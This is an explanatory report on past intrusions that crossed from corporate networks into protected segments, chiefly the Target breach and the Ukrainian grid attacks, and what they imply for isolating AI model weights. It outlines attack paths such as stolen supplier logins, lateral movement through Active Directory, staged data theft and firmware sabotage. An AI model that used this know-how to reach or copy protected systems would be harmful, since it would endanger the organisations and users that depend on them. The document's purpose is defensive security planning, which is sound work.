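# Intrusions that moved from corporate networks into protected segments, and what they imply for isolating AI model weights

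## Network segments, boundaries and model weights

Network segmentation divides an organisation's computer network into parts, called segments, and limits what may pass between them. A retailer may keep its payment terminals in one segment and its office computers in another, and an electricity company may separate its office computers from the machines that control its substations. Segmentation is meant to contain damage, so that an attacker who takes over an office laptop should find little of value within reach and meet an obstacle on the way to anything better. The most restricted segment usually holds the organisation's crown-jewel asset, which is what security staff call the system or data whose loss would harm it most.

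Companies that develop advanced AI have such an asset in their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These companies also run ordinary offices, with email and contractors, and many sell access to their models over the internet. The AI industry's public record makes it hard to judge how well a protected segment would keep weights safe at such a company. Older intrusions in other industries offer some evidence: at the US retailer Target in 2013, in Ukraine's electricity grid from 2015, at the shipping company Maersk in 2017, through SolarWinds' network software in 2019 and 2020, and at Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, in 2021. In each case, the harm occurred away from the systems the attackers first entered.

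### What enforces a segment

The most familiar device for separating segments is a firewall, which sits between two segments and checks each attempted connection against a list of rules. The rules specify which machine may contact which other machine, and with what kind of traffic, and the firewall blocks everything else. Separate accounts add another barrier, because a thief who steals an engineer's email login cannot use it inside the protected segment. Separate hardware goes further, because two segments on the same physical server share any flaws in that server.

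*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces long passages of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adapts them for AI companies. The catalogue lists routers, firewalls, virtualisation (software that makes one machine behave as several) and encryption with distinct keys as means of isolation. It treats physical separation as a matter of degree, from different racks in one room to different rooms to different sites. The extreme case is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside.

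Few segments can work without any openings, because staff have to log in, software needs updates, and results have to come out. The boundary of a segment is the set of all points at which data, commands, software or people's accounts can pass between it and another segment. The firewall is one such point, and others might be a vendor's remote-support tool, a backup server that copies files from both sides, or a technician's USB stick. NIST's catalogue distinguishes who may access information from where that information may travel. A boundary needs rules for both, since an account that is allowed to read a file can also be used to move it out of the segment.

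Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that firewalls and private network tunnels are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. In all three cases, the traffic can cross at a permitted point, where the firewall is configured to let it through.

### From a foothold to a protected segment

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment that gives an attacker control of their laptop. The laptop is now the attacker's foothold, the first machine or account they control. It holds nothing worth stealing, so the attacker looks for saved passwords, shared folders and other machines reachable over the network. A technician once logged in to repair the laptop and left reusable credentials for a support account in its memory. The same account works on several hundred other laptops, including a system administrator's.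 Lateral movement is the step from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation.

The administrator's machine matters because it can reach domain controllers and management systems. Domain controllers are the servers that run a directory service, often Microsoft's Active Directory, which most large organisations use to decide which account may use which machine. Whoever controls one can create accounts, reset passwords and grant permissions wherever machines trust that directory. Management systems are nearly as useful to an intruder because they install, monitor or configure other machines, so they already have the right to run commands on them.

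The firewall at the protected segment refuses connections from ordinary laptops but accepts them from one server that administrators use for maintenance. The attacker adds an account to the group allowed to use that server, logs in, and opens a session into the segment. The firewall allows the session because its source, destination and traffic type match the rules. The attack could have failed earlier if the segment had its own directory, where the new account would not have been valid, or if login had required a physical security key as well as a password.

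### Copying, altering and stopping

Which defences matter depends on what the attacker wants to do once inside the protected segment. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organisation without permission, requires a route out as well as a route in, and copying more data takes longer or is easier to detect. To alter or misuse a system, an attacker needs a way to send it commands and usually some understanding of how it works. For example, someone who wants to open circuit breakers has to learn the control software or take over an operator's screen. Destruction requires the least, because code that wipes disks needs no route out and no knowledge of what the disks are for.

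Security engineers call these aims confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Thiergart and colleagues want all three for the assets they cover. The defences do not substitute for one another. Limiting outgoing data slows theft but does nothing against a wiper, which is malware that destroys data. Good backups undo much of a wiper's damage but do not recover stolen copies. Likewise, a purely destructive incident shows that hostile code could get in, but it does not show that terabytes could have come out.

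Some of the cases also involve both information technology (IT), meaning office and business systems, and operational technology (OT), meaning systems that run physical equipment, such as pumps or switches. The main fear with OT is usually that somebody will misuse or stop the equipment, whereas with model weights it is usually that somebody will copy them. AI data centres have OT of their own, in their power and cooling, and Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on it can cut off service.

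### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A current AI model is a very long calculation. During training, computers adjust a huge quantity of numbers in that calculation until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the weights, and they are stored on disk as ordinary files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, estimated that the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, needed terabytes of storage. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

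A thief who copies the files avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. The computing power had an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is far smaller and more people need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

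A thief who copies model weights leaves the owner's original in place, and the owner's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a weight file gives its holder a working model at once. Stolen know-how is much less useful to someone who lacks the computers and engineers to apply it. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone run, fine-tune or inspect the model, according to the British defence think tank RUSI (2026). If the weight file is encrypted, a thief also needs the keys. But the chips have to calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the unencrypted weights exist somewhere whenever the model is in use.

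Daily work rules out locking the files in a vault:

- Training changes the weights constantly. Long training runs also save checkpoints, from which the work can resume after a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model.
- Serving answers, which engineers call inference, requires the weights in the memory of the chips that produce each reply.
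- Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and it changes the weights again.
- Internal study, or mechanistic interpretability, examines the calculations inside a model to find out how it produces its outputs.

RAND also considers cases where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, which puts the weights outside the developer's segment.

RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to its full weights. Customers want the text it produces, and engineers who fine-tune it want a better model, so both can usually work through a narrow software interface instead of handling the files. This makes a protected segment for weights plausible, because only a limited set of systems has to be inside it and everyone else can send requests from outside. Each interface that carries those requests is a crossing point and therefore part of the segment's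 boundary.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to propose five security levels for systems that hold model weights. For each level, it names a class of attacker the system should withstand and lists the minimum measures this would probably take. The table shows the levels and some of the measures each one adds for the weights themselves.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Some of the measures for weights |
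|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Sensitive data stays internal; best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central, restricted storage; access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
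| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. These are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them as a scale. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the levels but rename them WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, because they add a parallel scale for research know-how.

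### The weight enclave and the connected company

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard. The non-profit group began work in March 2025 with security engineers from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. It concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decided to. According to the draft, commercial AI chips still fall short of its requirements.

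The design centres on the weight enclave, a segment that holds model weights and only the systems that must read them directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and internal study take place there. Each enclave occupies a single site, only tested and signed code may run in it, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The enclaves sit within a larger air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, where researchers work and AI models run experiments in confined environments. Material from outside enters this network through a physically separate staging area, after screening.

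An intruder on the internet would thus have to cross the air gap and then the enclave's own boundary. The draft in one place calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but it lets code and requests pass into them from the surrounding network, so only the outer layer is air-gapped in the ordinary sense. That layer may span several sites over encrypted links, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

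A company that builds an enclave inside its ordinary network has the inner boundary but not the outer one. The inboxes and support accounts through which intrusions commonly begin are just outside that single boundary. Companies face commercial pressure to adopt this arrangement because customers expect a model to be always online, whereas the SL5 Network serves development, training and a company's internal use. In the talk *Security*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but cautioned that no public statement supports this. If the estimate is roughly right, the connected company is the case that matters in practice, and it is also the one that most resembles the victims of the five intrusions.

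Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. Chips train and run models in the computing zone, and a storage zone holds the data. The access zone faces users and the internet, receiving requests to the models and handling data transfers in both directions. Administrators configure everything else from the management zone, which also connects to a small controller on each server's motherboard. This controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change the server's firmware, so an intruder in the management zone may not need to go through the access zone. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise warns that a compromise of the management layer can spread across a whole cluster. It adds that the enormous traffic between chips during training makes conventional segmentation and inspection less useful inside the cluster,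 which makes the boundary around it more important.

NIST released SP 800-239 as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson invited comments until 25 September. The draft leaves buildings, staff and operational technology to a related effort, and says that established standards specific to AI data-centre security are lacking. Following it is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that a final version may be included in federal procurement requirements.

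The five cases suggest five ways an enclave in a connected company could fail. An attacker can get into the company through a supplier's account, which is how the Target breach began. An intruder who has staff passwords can use the same remote access that staff use every day, as happened in the Ukrainian grid. Where both sides of a boundary trust the same directory service, control of that service can amount to control of both sides, a danger illustrated by NotPetya, the destructive malware that struck Maersk. A routine update from a trusted software maker can carry hostile code across a boundary, as happened to SolarWinds' customers. And a segment that no attacker has entered may still have to stop if its work depends on systems outside it, a possibility raised by the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

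## Supplier access and the Target breach of 2013

Supplier access is an account or connection that a company gives an outside firm for a narrow purpose, such as letting a repair firm submit invoices or an equipment maker read the error logs of the machines it services. Most large companies grant this kind of access. They then depend on the supplier's security as well as their own, because anyone who steals the supplier's login can use it.

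A supplier's software can let attackers in without a stolen login. In the SolarWinds case, customers installed a malicious update and gave it the product's usual privileges. An attacker with a supplier's login, by contrast, has to connect from outside and can at first do only what the account allows, and the company can monitor or cancel the account.

The best-known abuse of supplier access is the theft of payment-card data from Target. Much of the public chronology comes from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote from press reports, testimony and analyses by security firms. The staff did not have Target's forensic findings, so several of the dates below come from what unnamed investigators told journalists.

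### The breach by date

The intrusion apparently began at Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, emails carrying malware reached Fazio's employees at least two months before the card thefts started, and the attackers used them to steal the login that Target had issued to the firm. Two sources identified the malware as Citadel, a password stealer, but Krebs could not confirm this. Investigators also told Krebs that Fazio relied mainly on a free antivirus tool that scans only on demand and is not licensed for companies. Fazio maintained that its security complied with industry practice, and told SecurityWeek that Target was the only customer it dealt with remotely in this way. Krebs thought the attackers probably had not singled out Fazio, because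 criminals often send such emails widely and only later look through their victims for interesting connections.

The Senate staff used 12 November 2013 as the date the attackers entered Target's network, while KrebsOnSecurity (2014) gave 15 November in the post that first named Fazio. Between 15 and 28 November the attackers tested malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November it was running on most of them.

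The basic version of the malware sold on criminal forums for around $2,000. A McAfee director called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Homeland Security official considered the malware in the attack "incredibly sophisticated". The malware read card details from each till's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted before the till sent them on for payment. This was the one point where encryption could not protect the data, and model weights are just as exposed in the memory of running chips.

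On 30 November the attackers also installed a second kind of malware on a server inside Target to send the stolen data out. They updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's FireEye detection software reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation, and its Symantec antivirus had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not act on the alerts and had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. The Senate Commerce Committee staff concede that the FireEye alert carried only a generic label, "malware.binary", which could have looked like a false alarm if the system raised alerts often.

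From 2 December, the malware sent the data as unencrypted files through another compromised server to at least one machine in Russia. It did so only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Central time, presumably to hide the transfers in busy daytime traffic. Over two weeks the attackers collected 11 GB. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about three and a half years. The Senate staff point out that a list of approved destinations for file transfers could have blocked the uploads.

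Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December and had removed most of the malware by 15 December. Krebs broke the story on 18 December, and Target confirmed it the next day.

The thieves took details of some 40 million credit and debit cards. In January 2014 Target added that they had also taken names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million customers. The often-quoted total of 110 million adds these two figures, so it may count some people twice. *Attorney General Racine Announces $18.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Target Corporation*, published by the D.C. Attorney General's office when the case was settled in 2017, gave slightly different counts of more than 41 million card accounts and contact details for more than 60 million customers. The Senate staff found no public explanation of how the attackers reached the contact details,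 which were a separate data set from the card details.

### From the billing account to the tills

Fazio, the supplier, installed cooling equipment, but stated that it connected to Target's systems only to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. A former Target employee told KrebsOnSecurity that nearly all contractors used an external billing system called Ariba and a web portal for contracts. On this evidence, the attackers' foothold was in administrative software. Nothing public suggests that they touched a heating control, although popular accounts say they entered through the air conditioning.

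The main gap in the record is how the hackers got from there to the tills. The Senate staff say the reports do not make this clear. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, a later investigation by US states found that the hackers used the supplier's credentials to reach a "gateway server" and then installed malware. This finding supports the account of how they entered but leaves out the steps between entry and the tills.

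A former member of Target's security team gave Krebs an explanation that the source acknowledged was speculation. Target's own administrators maintained the billing system from inside, and they probably logged in with accounts from Active Directory, the company's central directory service, so the server behind the supplier portal must have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. An attacker who took over that server could have used the connection, or captured an administrator's login, to go further, even if the supplier's account had no permission to do so.

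Another theory is that the attackers used a default account, one that a product creates during installation. The malware copied card data from the tills to a collection server inside Target, where it logged in as "Best1_user". KrebsOnSecurity (2014) pointed out that a monitoring product from BMC Software creates an administrator-level account with this name. Dell SecureWorks, a security company, suggested that the attackers might have taken over that account to move around the network.

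BMC replied that it had not generated the password in the malware, and that nothing suggested its products had been compromised. According to its documentation, nobody could use the account to log in to a machine. Krebs answered that the denial did not rule out that the attackers had used an account created by BMC's software. But the account name may have been a disguise. Another part of the malware was named BladeLogic, after a different BMC product, and McAfee concluded that this was camouflage.

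The Senate Commerce Committee staff treated the use of a default account as a theory and noted that nobody had explained how the attackers found the password. Even if the theory is right, it explains little about how the attackers first reached the tills, because the login was part of the step that moved card data off tills they had already infected.

### Certified separation and actual separation

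Target's chief financial officer testified that an assessor had certified the company in September 2013 under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the rules that card companies impose on merchants. Target's annual report described the certificate as covering "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The payment systems therefore had a defined boundary, at least on paper, two months before the thieves arrived.

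Days after the breach became public, Target hired security consultants from Verizon in anticipation of lawsuits from banks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their confidential report, which provides evidence on whether the networks were separated in practice. Working from 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014, the consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including tills and servers in shops. They could communicate with tills directly from the core network. In one test, they took over deli scales in one store and used them to contact tills in another.

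The consultants also found many ways to gain the privileges needed for such a move. Several servers held a file of valid login details, and some internal systems still had default or weak administrator passwords. The consultants eventually used these to obtain domain administrator access, which amounts to control of the directory service. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86 percent. Target scanned thoroughly for known flaws, but the consultants reported that staff fixed the flaws found late or not at all.

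In the external test, from 3 to 14 February 2014, Verizon's consultants tried to break in from the internet and failed to gain control of any system they tested. Target had been repairing its defences for weeks by then, so the result may make them look stronger than they were in November 2013. The contrast with the internal test still matters for supplier access, because a supplier's login lets its user start behind at least part of the outer defences, and Target's inner defences were much weaker.

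The Verizon report is limited evidence. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine. The consultants started after the theft and showed what they could do, which may differ from what the thieves did. Someone who can send messages to a till also cannot necessarily install software on it, although domain administrator access would provide much of what is needed.

It is also unclear how to reconcile the certificate with the Verizon findings. The assessor may have examined the payment systems without testing the paths that led to them, the network may have changed after September, or the assessor may have been wrong. In each case the certificate was poor evidence about what an intruder elsewhere in the company could reach.

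The states' lawyers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. In May 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. The Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* also required Target to separate its cardholder systems from the rest of its network, scan and map the connections between the two, and run a program of test attacks. Target had to apply the card industry's standard to the cardholder systems and to any other component whose compromise would affect them, which would include many management systems. It also agreed to audit its suppliers' compliance, control their accounts, and take a "reasonable and risk-based approach" to adding a second login factor to those accounts.

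Target's duties to map connections, keep the segments apart and control supplier accounts lapsed after five years. The duty to run test attacks is not listed as expiring. An outside assessor had to report on Target's safeguards within about a year, but the Attorneys General agreed to treat that report as confidential, so the public cannot use it to check whether Target kept the segments apart as promised.

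### Would segmentation have stopped the thieves?

Security writers often cite the Target breach as proof that segmentation works. They argue that the thieves entered through an unimportant part of the network and crossed to the tills without meeting an effective barrier, and that a proper boundary would have blocked them.

There is good evidence that the intruders crossed from Target's corporate network to its tills. Target itself traced their entry to a supplier's stolen credentials, and malware certainly ended up on the tills, but the evidence does not show the route they took between the two.

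Probably nothing effective blocked the intruders' movement through the network, but this is less certain. Verizon's findings support it strongly if the documents are genuine and the network in January resembled the network in November. The Senate staff, more cautiously, wrote only that the movement suggested a failure to isolate sensitive systems properly.

The weakest step is the claim that a boundary would have blocked the crossing, because nobody outside the investigation knows how the thieves reached the tills. If they connected directly from an office server, a firewall rule would have stopped that connection. But a retailer with some 1,800 stores has to update its tills from a central system, and any boundary around the tills must let that system through. Thieves who controlled the system, or an administrator's account on it, could have used the permitted connection. Avivah Litan, an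 analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that Target could reasonably have skipped two-factor logins for minor suppliers if it believed its network was properly segmented, but that an intruder who gained higher privileges in Active Directory might have bridged the segments.

Another objection is that working detection might have been enough. The first FireEye alerts came on 30 November, two days before any card data left. If staff had acted on them, they might have prevented most or all of the loss without changing the network. The Senate staff based their analysis on the idea that an attacker has to complete every step of an intrusion, so the defender needs to stop only one. They listed missed chances at nearly every step, from Fazio's antivirus to the outgoing file transfers. On that view, segmentation is one of several measures that might each have been enough, and the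 breach gives no special reason to prefer it.

Unlike an alarm, a boundary works when nobody is paying attention. It also slows an intruder down, which gives staff more time to notice the alarms. At Target, the attackers had malware on most of the tills only 18 days after they got in. It seems that an enforced and tested boundary would have removed the easy routes Verizon found and would probably have slowed the thieves down, but the record does not show that it would have stopped them.

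### Supplier access in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still enter through outside firms. In April 2025 intruders disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), whose chairman, Archie Norman, described the attack to MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The intruders got in on 17 April by impersonating a specific person whose details they had, and the point of entry partly involved a third party. Staff noticed two days later. M&S shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

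Norman said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems, including contractors, and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them. A company like M&S should therefore assume that attackers can get through its outer perimeter. Norman also acknowledged that the mix of old and new systems made the network hard to divide into compartments, though a colleague added that more than half of the systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

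The supplier's exact role is disputed. SC Media's *Third-party breach reportedly facilitated M&S hack* relayed a single-source Reuters report that the attackers used the M&S logins of at least two employees of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company. Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract following spring cyber attack* reported that TCS told Parliament it had found no sign of compromise in its own network and that the breach took place in the client's environment. Both statements could be true, because an attacker who tricks a client into resetting a contractor's password does not need to enter the contractor's network.

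Anthropic had a supplier incident in April 2026. It had given a limited group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Bloomberg found that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

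Anthropic said it was investigating and had detected no compromise of its own systems or any breach beyond the supplier's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The group used the model regularly, but none of these accounts mentions anyone copying its weights. The case is therefore evidence that a supplier's access can expose a restricted model, but not that the boundary around the weights failed.

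It also involved two suppliers, and information leaked by one made access through the other more useful. Target had exposed similarly useful information on its public supplier pages, which offered spreadsheets for air-conditioning contractors. Krebs found that hidden data in one spreadsheet revealed an employee's username and the name of an internal Windows domain.

### Supplier accounts near model weights

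A company that trains large models depends on many outside firms, and some of them need accounts on systems close to the machines that hold the weights. The table lists the kinds of firms most likely to need this access, what the access is for, and what it should not reach.

| Outside firm | Purpose of its access | What the access must not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre contractor | Power, cooling and door systems | The network that manages the servers |
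| Hardware maintainer | Error logs, firmware, replacement parts | The memory of running chips; disks that still hold weights |
| Cloud provider | Hosting and operating the machines | Encryption keys and unencrypted weights |
| Data supplier | Delivery of training material | Anything beyond the place of delivery |
| Evaluation contractor | Questions to a model and its answers | Weight files and models outside the contract |

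The cloud provider is the hardest case, because whoever operates a server can normally read its memory. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that block such access even from the machine that hosts them. Today's products do not fully do this. The hardware maintainer is the next hardest, because it may work through the motherboard controllers that can change a server's firmware.

The Target case suggests that the other firms should examine the server a supplier logs in to, as well as the supplier's account. Fazio's permissions were probably narrow enough. If the former employee's guess is right, the problem was that the billing server also accepted logins from Target's administrators and could reach the corporate network. A contractor's portal at an AI company should therefore run on a server that has no route to the weight enclave, and no account used on that server, including an administrator's,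 should be valid inside the enclave. The server should be isolated in the same way from the systems that deploy code to the enclave, back up its files or hold its keys, since control of any of them could give an attacker as much access as a login would.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes supplier controls, most of which refer to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. A company would keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is. It would assess all suppliers continuously against the same baseline, write its security requirements into contracts so that they also bind subcontractors, and screen outside developers who work on critical components.

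Continuous assessment would probably have flagged Fazio's antivirus tool. The inventory might have done harm, because a refrigeration firm that sends invoices through a billing portal would rank near the bottom. Target seems to have ranked its suppliers this way. A person who had managed them told KrebsOnSecurity that only those with direct access to confidential information received one-time login codes, and that firms like Fazio got very little attention. An inventory for a weight enclave should rank each supplier by what an intruder could reach from its account, as well as by the importance of its service.

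The draft also calls for several sources of critical components, so that no single supplier becomes a point of failure. This is sensible for parts, but each additional supplier that needs an account gives the company another login to protect.

More of the protection in the SL5 design comes from measures outside the supplier chapter. The air gap around the SL5 Network prevents suppliers from logging in from their own offices. When suppliers come on site, someone with the highest of five internal clearances must escort them at all times, and the company logs everything the suppliers do. Material from data suppliers must pass through the staging area, although the drafters concede that current screening cannot reliably catch hostile content from a sophisticated attacker.

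A connected company can copy the escort and the staging area but not the air gap, so it has to decide for each supplier whether remote access ends outside the enclave or crosses its boundary. Access for a data or evaluation contractor should clearly end outside. A maintainer that wants to diagnose faults remotely will ask for access inside the enclave, and if the company refuses, expensive chips may sit idle until an engineer arrives.

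### Testing what a supplier's account can reach

Target's experience argues for tests that start where a supplier starts. An attack from the internet, such as Verizon's in February 2014, mostly measures the outer defences. A more useful exercise for a weight enclave would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff map every machine that a supplier's account can contact, and then every machine that those machines can contact.
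2. Testers receive a working login from the least important supplier and try to reach the enclave.
3. They try again with full control of the server behind the supplier's portal, and then with a stolen administrator account from the corporate directory.
4. They set off an alarm on purpose, and somebody times how long the security team takes to act on it.

The starting points should include devices that people don't usually think of as computers, such as the deli scales at Target. In an AI data centre, these include cooling controllers and door readers, which outside firms often maintain. The company should repeat the exercise whenever it adds a supplier or changes the network, because a certificate issued in September may no longer describe the network in November.

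A successful penetration test proves that a path exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that there is none, because consultants usually have only weeks and a fixed fee. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

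## Permitted remote access and the Ukrainian grid attacks

Permitted remote access is a crossing that an organisation's staff use every day to work inside a protected segment from outside it. An engineer in an electricity company's office, for example, may open a session on a machine that controls substations. Such staff need logins that lead to the protected systems, whereas Target never meant its refrigeration contractor's billing login to lead to the tills.

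Remote access usually runs through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes a distant computer behave as if it were plugged into the protected segment. Some companies add a jump host, a server that staff must log in to before they can reach anything else. The boundary has to admit these sessions because work depends on them, so an intruder with a valid account can get through without exploiting a flaw in it. Staff may even have forgotten the account, as with the old remote-access account that attackers used to enter Colonial Pipeline's network in 2021.

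On 23 December 2015, attackers used permitted remote access to cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by a cyberattack. The fullest reconstruction is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by three analysts from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The other main account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. It relies on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. The SANS analysts saw some forensic data but had no recordings of network traffic from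 the attack.

### December 2015, from email to open breakers

The intrusion apparently began in the spring of 2015 with emails to office staff that had Word and Excel files attached. When a recipient opened a file, a pop-up urged them to enable macros, small programs inside the document. Anyone who agreed installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gives an outsider control of the computer. Macros are a normal feature of Microsoft Office, and the SANS analysts found no sign that the attackers exploited a software flaw at this stage.

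According to E-ISAC, the attackers had access for more than six months before the blackout. They collected passwords, apparently by recording keystrokes, and gained wider privileges in the business network. They then probably abandoned the infected machines and worked as ordinary logged-in users, which let them find the VPN connections from the business network to the control network. These VPNs seem to have required only a password.

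ICS-CERT was more cautious about the early steps. All three companies had found BlackEnergy on their systems, but the investigators could not establish that it played a part in the attack, and they did not know how the attackers obtained the passwords. Both accounts agree that the attackers reached the control systems through legitimate remote connections, using stolen credentials or accounts they had created.

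The attackers then learned to operate the three companies' distribution management systems, the software dispatchers use to monitor and switch the local grid. Each company used a different system. The attackers also wrote malicious firmware for the converters that carry commands from the control network to substation equipment. The SANS analysts had high confidence that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

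The attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of each other. In most cases, the attackers took over a dispatcher's workstation with a remote-administration tool that the company had installed for its own use. Dispatchers lost control of their keyboards and mice but could watch on screen as the attackers opened circuit breakers. The attackers opened other breakers by running the dispatchers' software on a remote machine and sending commands to the company's server through the VPN.

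Some press reports blamed the blackout on BlackEnergy or on KillDisk, a program that erases files and stops Windows from starting. The SANS analysts rejected this because neither program contained anything that could open a breaker. The attackers opened the breakers themselves through the control software.

The number of substations that lost power is uncertain. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three distributors, reported that it lost 30 substations for three hours, starting at about 3:35 p.m. E-ISAC counted at least 27 across all three companies and suspected that the true number was higher, as it must have been if Kyivoblenergo's count was correct. ICS-CERT reported that attackers operated breakers at more than 50 substations, though some may not have lost power entirely.

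### Slowing the recovery

The attackers had also prepared to keep the power off. They changed the passwords of key systems and overwrote the firmware in some of the converters, leaving those converters beyond even the manufacturer's ability to repair, so dispatchers who regained their workstations still could not send commands to the affected substations. KillDisk wiped machines in grid operations, management, finance and human resources.

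About 30 minutes before the first breaker opened at one company, the attackers scheduled the backup power supply of its main data centre to shut down several hours later. At another, they disabled an internal telephone server, which cut off regional offices and substations. Thousands of automated calls also blocked a call centre. The SANS analysts first thought the calls were meant to hide the extent of the outage, but later decided they were more likely meant to frustrate customers.

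The companies restored supply by switching to manual operation, with staff working the breakers at the substations instead of from a control room. Kessler writes in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that most customers had electricity again in less than six hours. ICS-CERT noted that the companies had no plan for an attacker taking over the control system, but their staff were used to manual work. Grids that depend more on automation, including those in the United States, might have recovered more slowly. The Ukrainian companies were still operating under constraints in March 2016.

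The damage was fairly brief, but the boundary did little to limit it. The companies could reverse the main harm by closing the breakers again, an option that has no equivalent after a theft of weights.

### The attacks of 2016 and 2022

In 2021, the US government attributed the 2015 attack to Russian state actors in an update to the public version of ICS-CERT's alert. Security researchers generally link the attack to Sandworm, a group associated with Russian military intelligence that also released NotPetya. They have also linked Sandworm to two later attacks on Ukraine's grid, but the public knows less about how the intruders reached the control segment in those cases.

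On 17 December 2016, attackers caused a brief blackout at a transmission substation in Kyiv, this time using malware to issue the commands. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) explained that the program could send instructions in several of the languages that grid equipment uses, and that it waited for a preset time before acting. After two hours it started a second component that wiped data. The malware needed far less human work during the blackout than the manual method of 2015, and attackers could in principle run it at many sites at once.

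Slowik, who worked at the industrial security firm Dragos, wrote that the route from the business network to the control network "remains elusive". The intruders were in the business network by October 2016. On 1 December they took over a device that was either attached to both networks or reachable from the business side. They created two accounts on it and switched off its event log in about a minute, which suggests they used a script. They most likely reached the control network by capturing passwords on office machines and using them for a remote login or an existing VPN connection.

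Once inside, the attackers tried one administrator password on more than 100 machines, and they spread the malware with ordinary Windows commands and stolen logins. Investigators also recovered a custom backdoor, a hidden means of access, from the network, but Slowik saw no evidence that the attackers needed it to place the malware. They seem to have relied on valid accounts to move towards the breakers.

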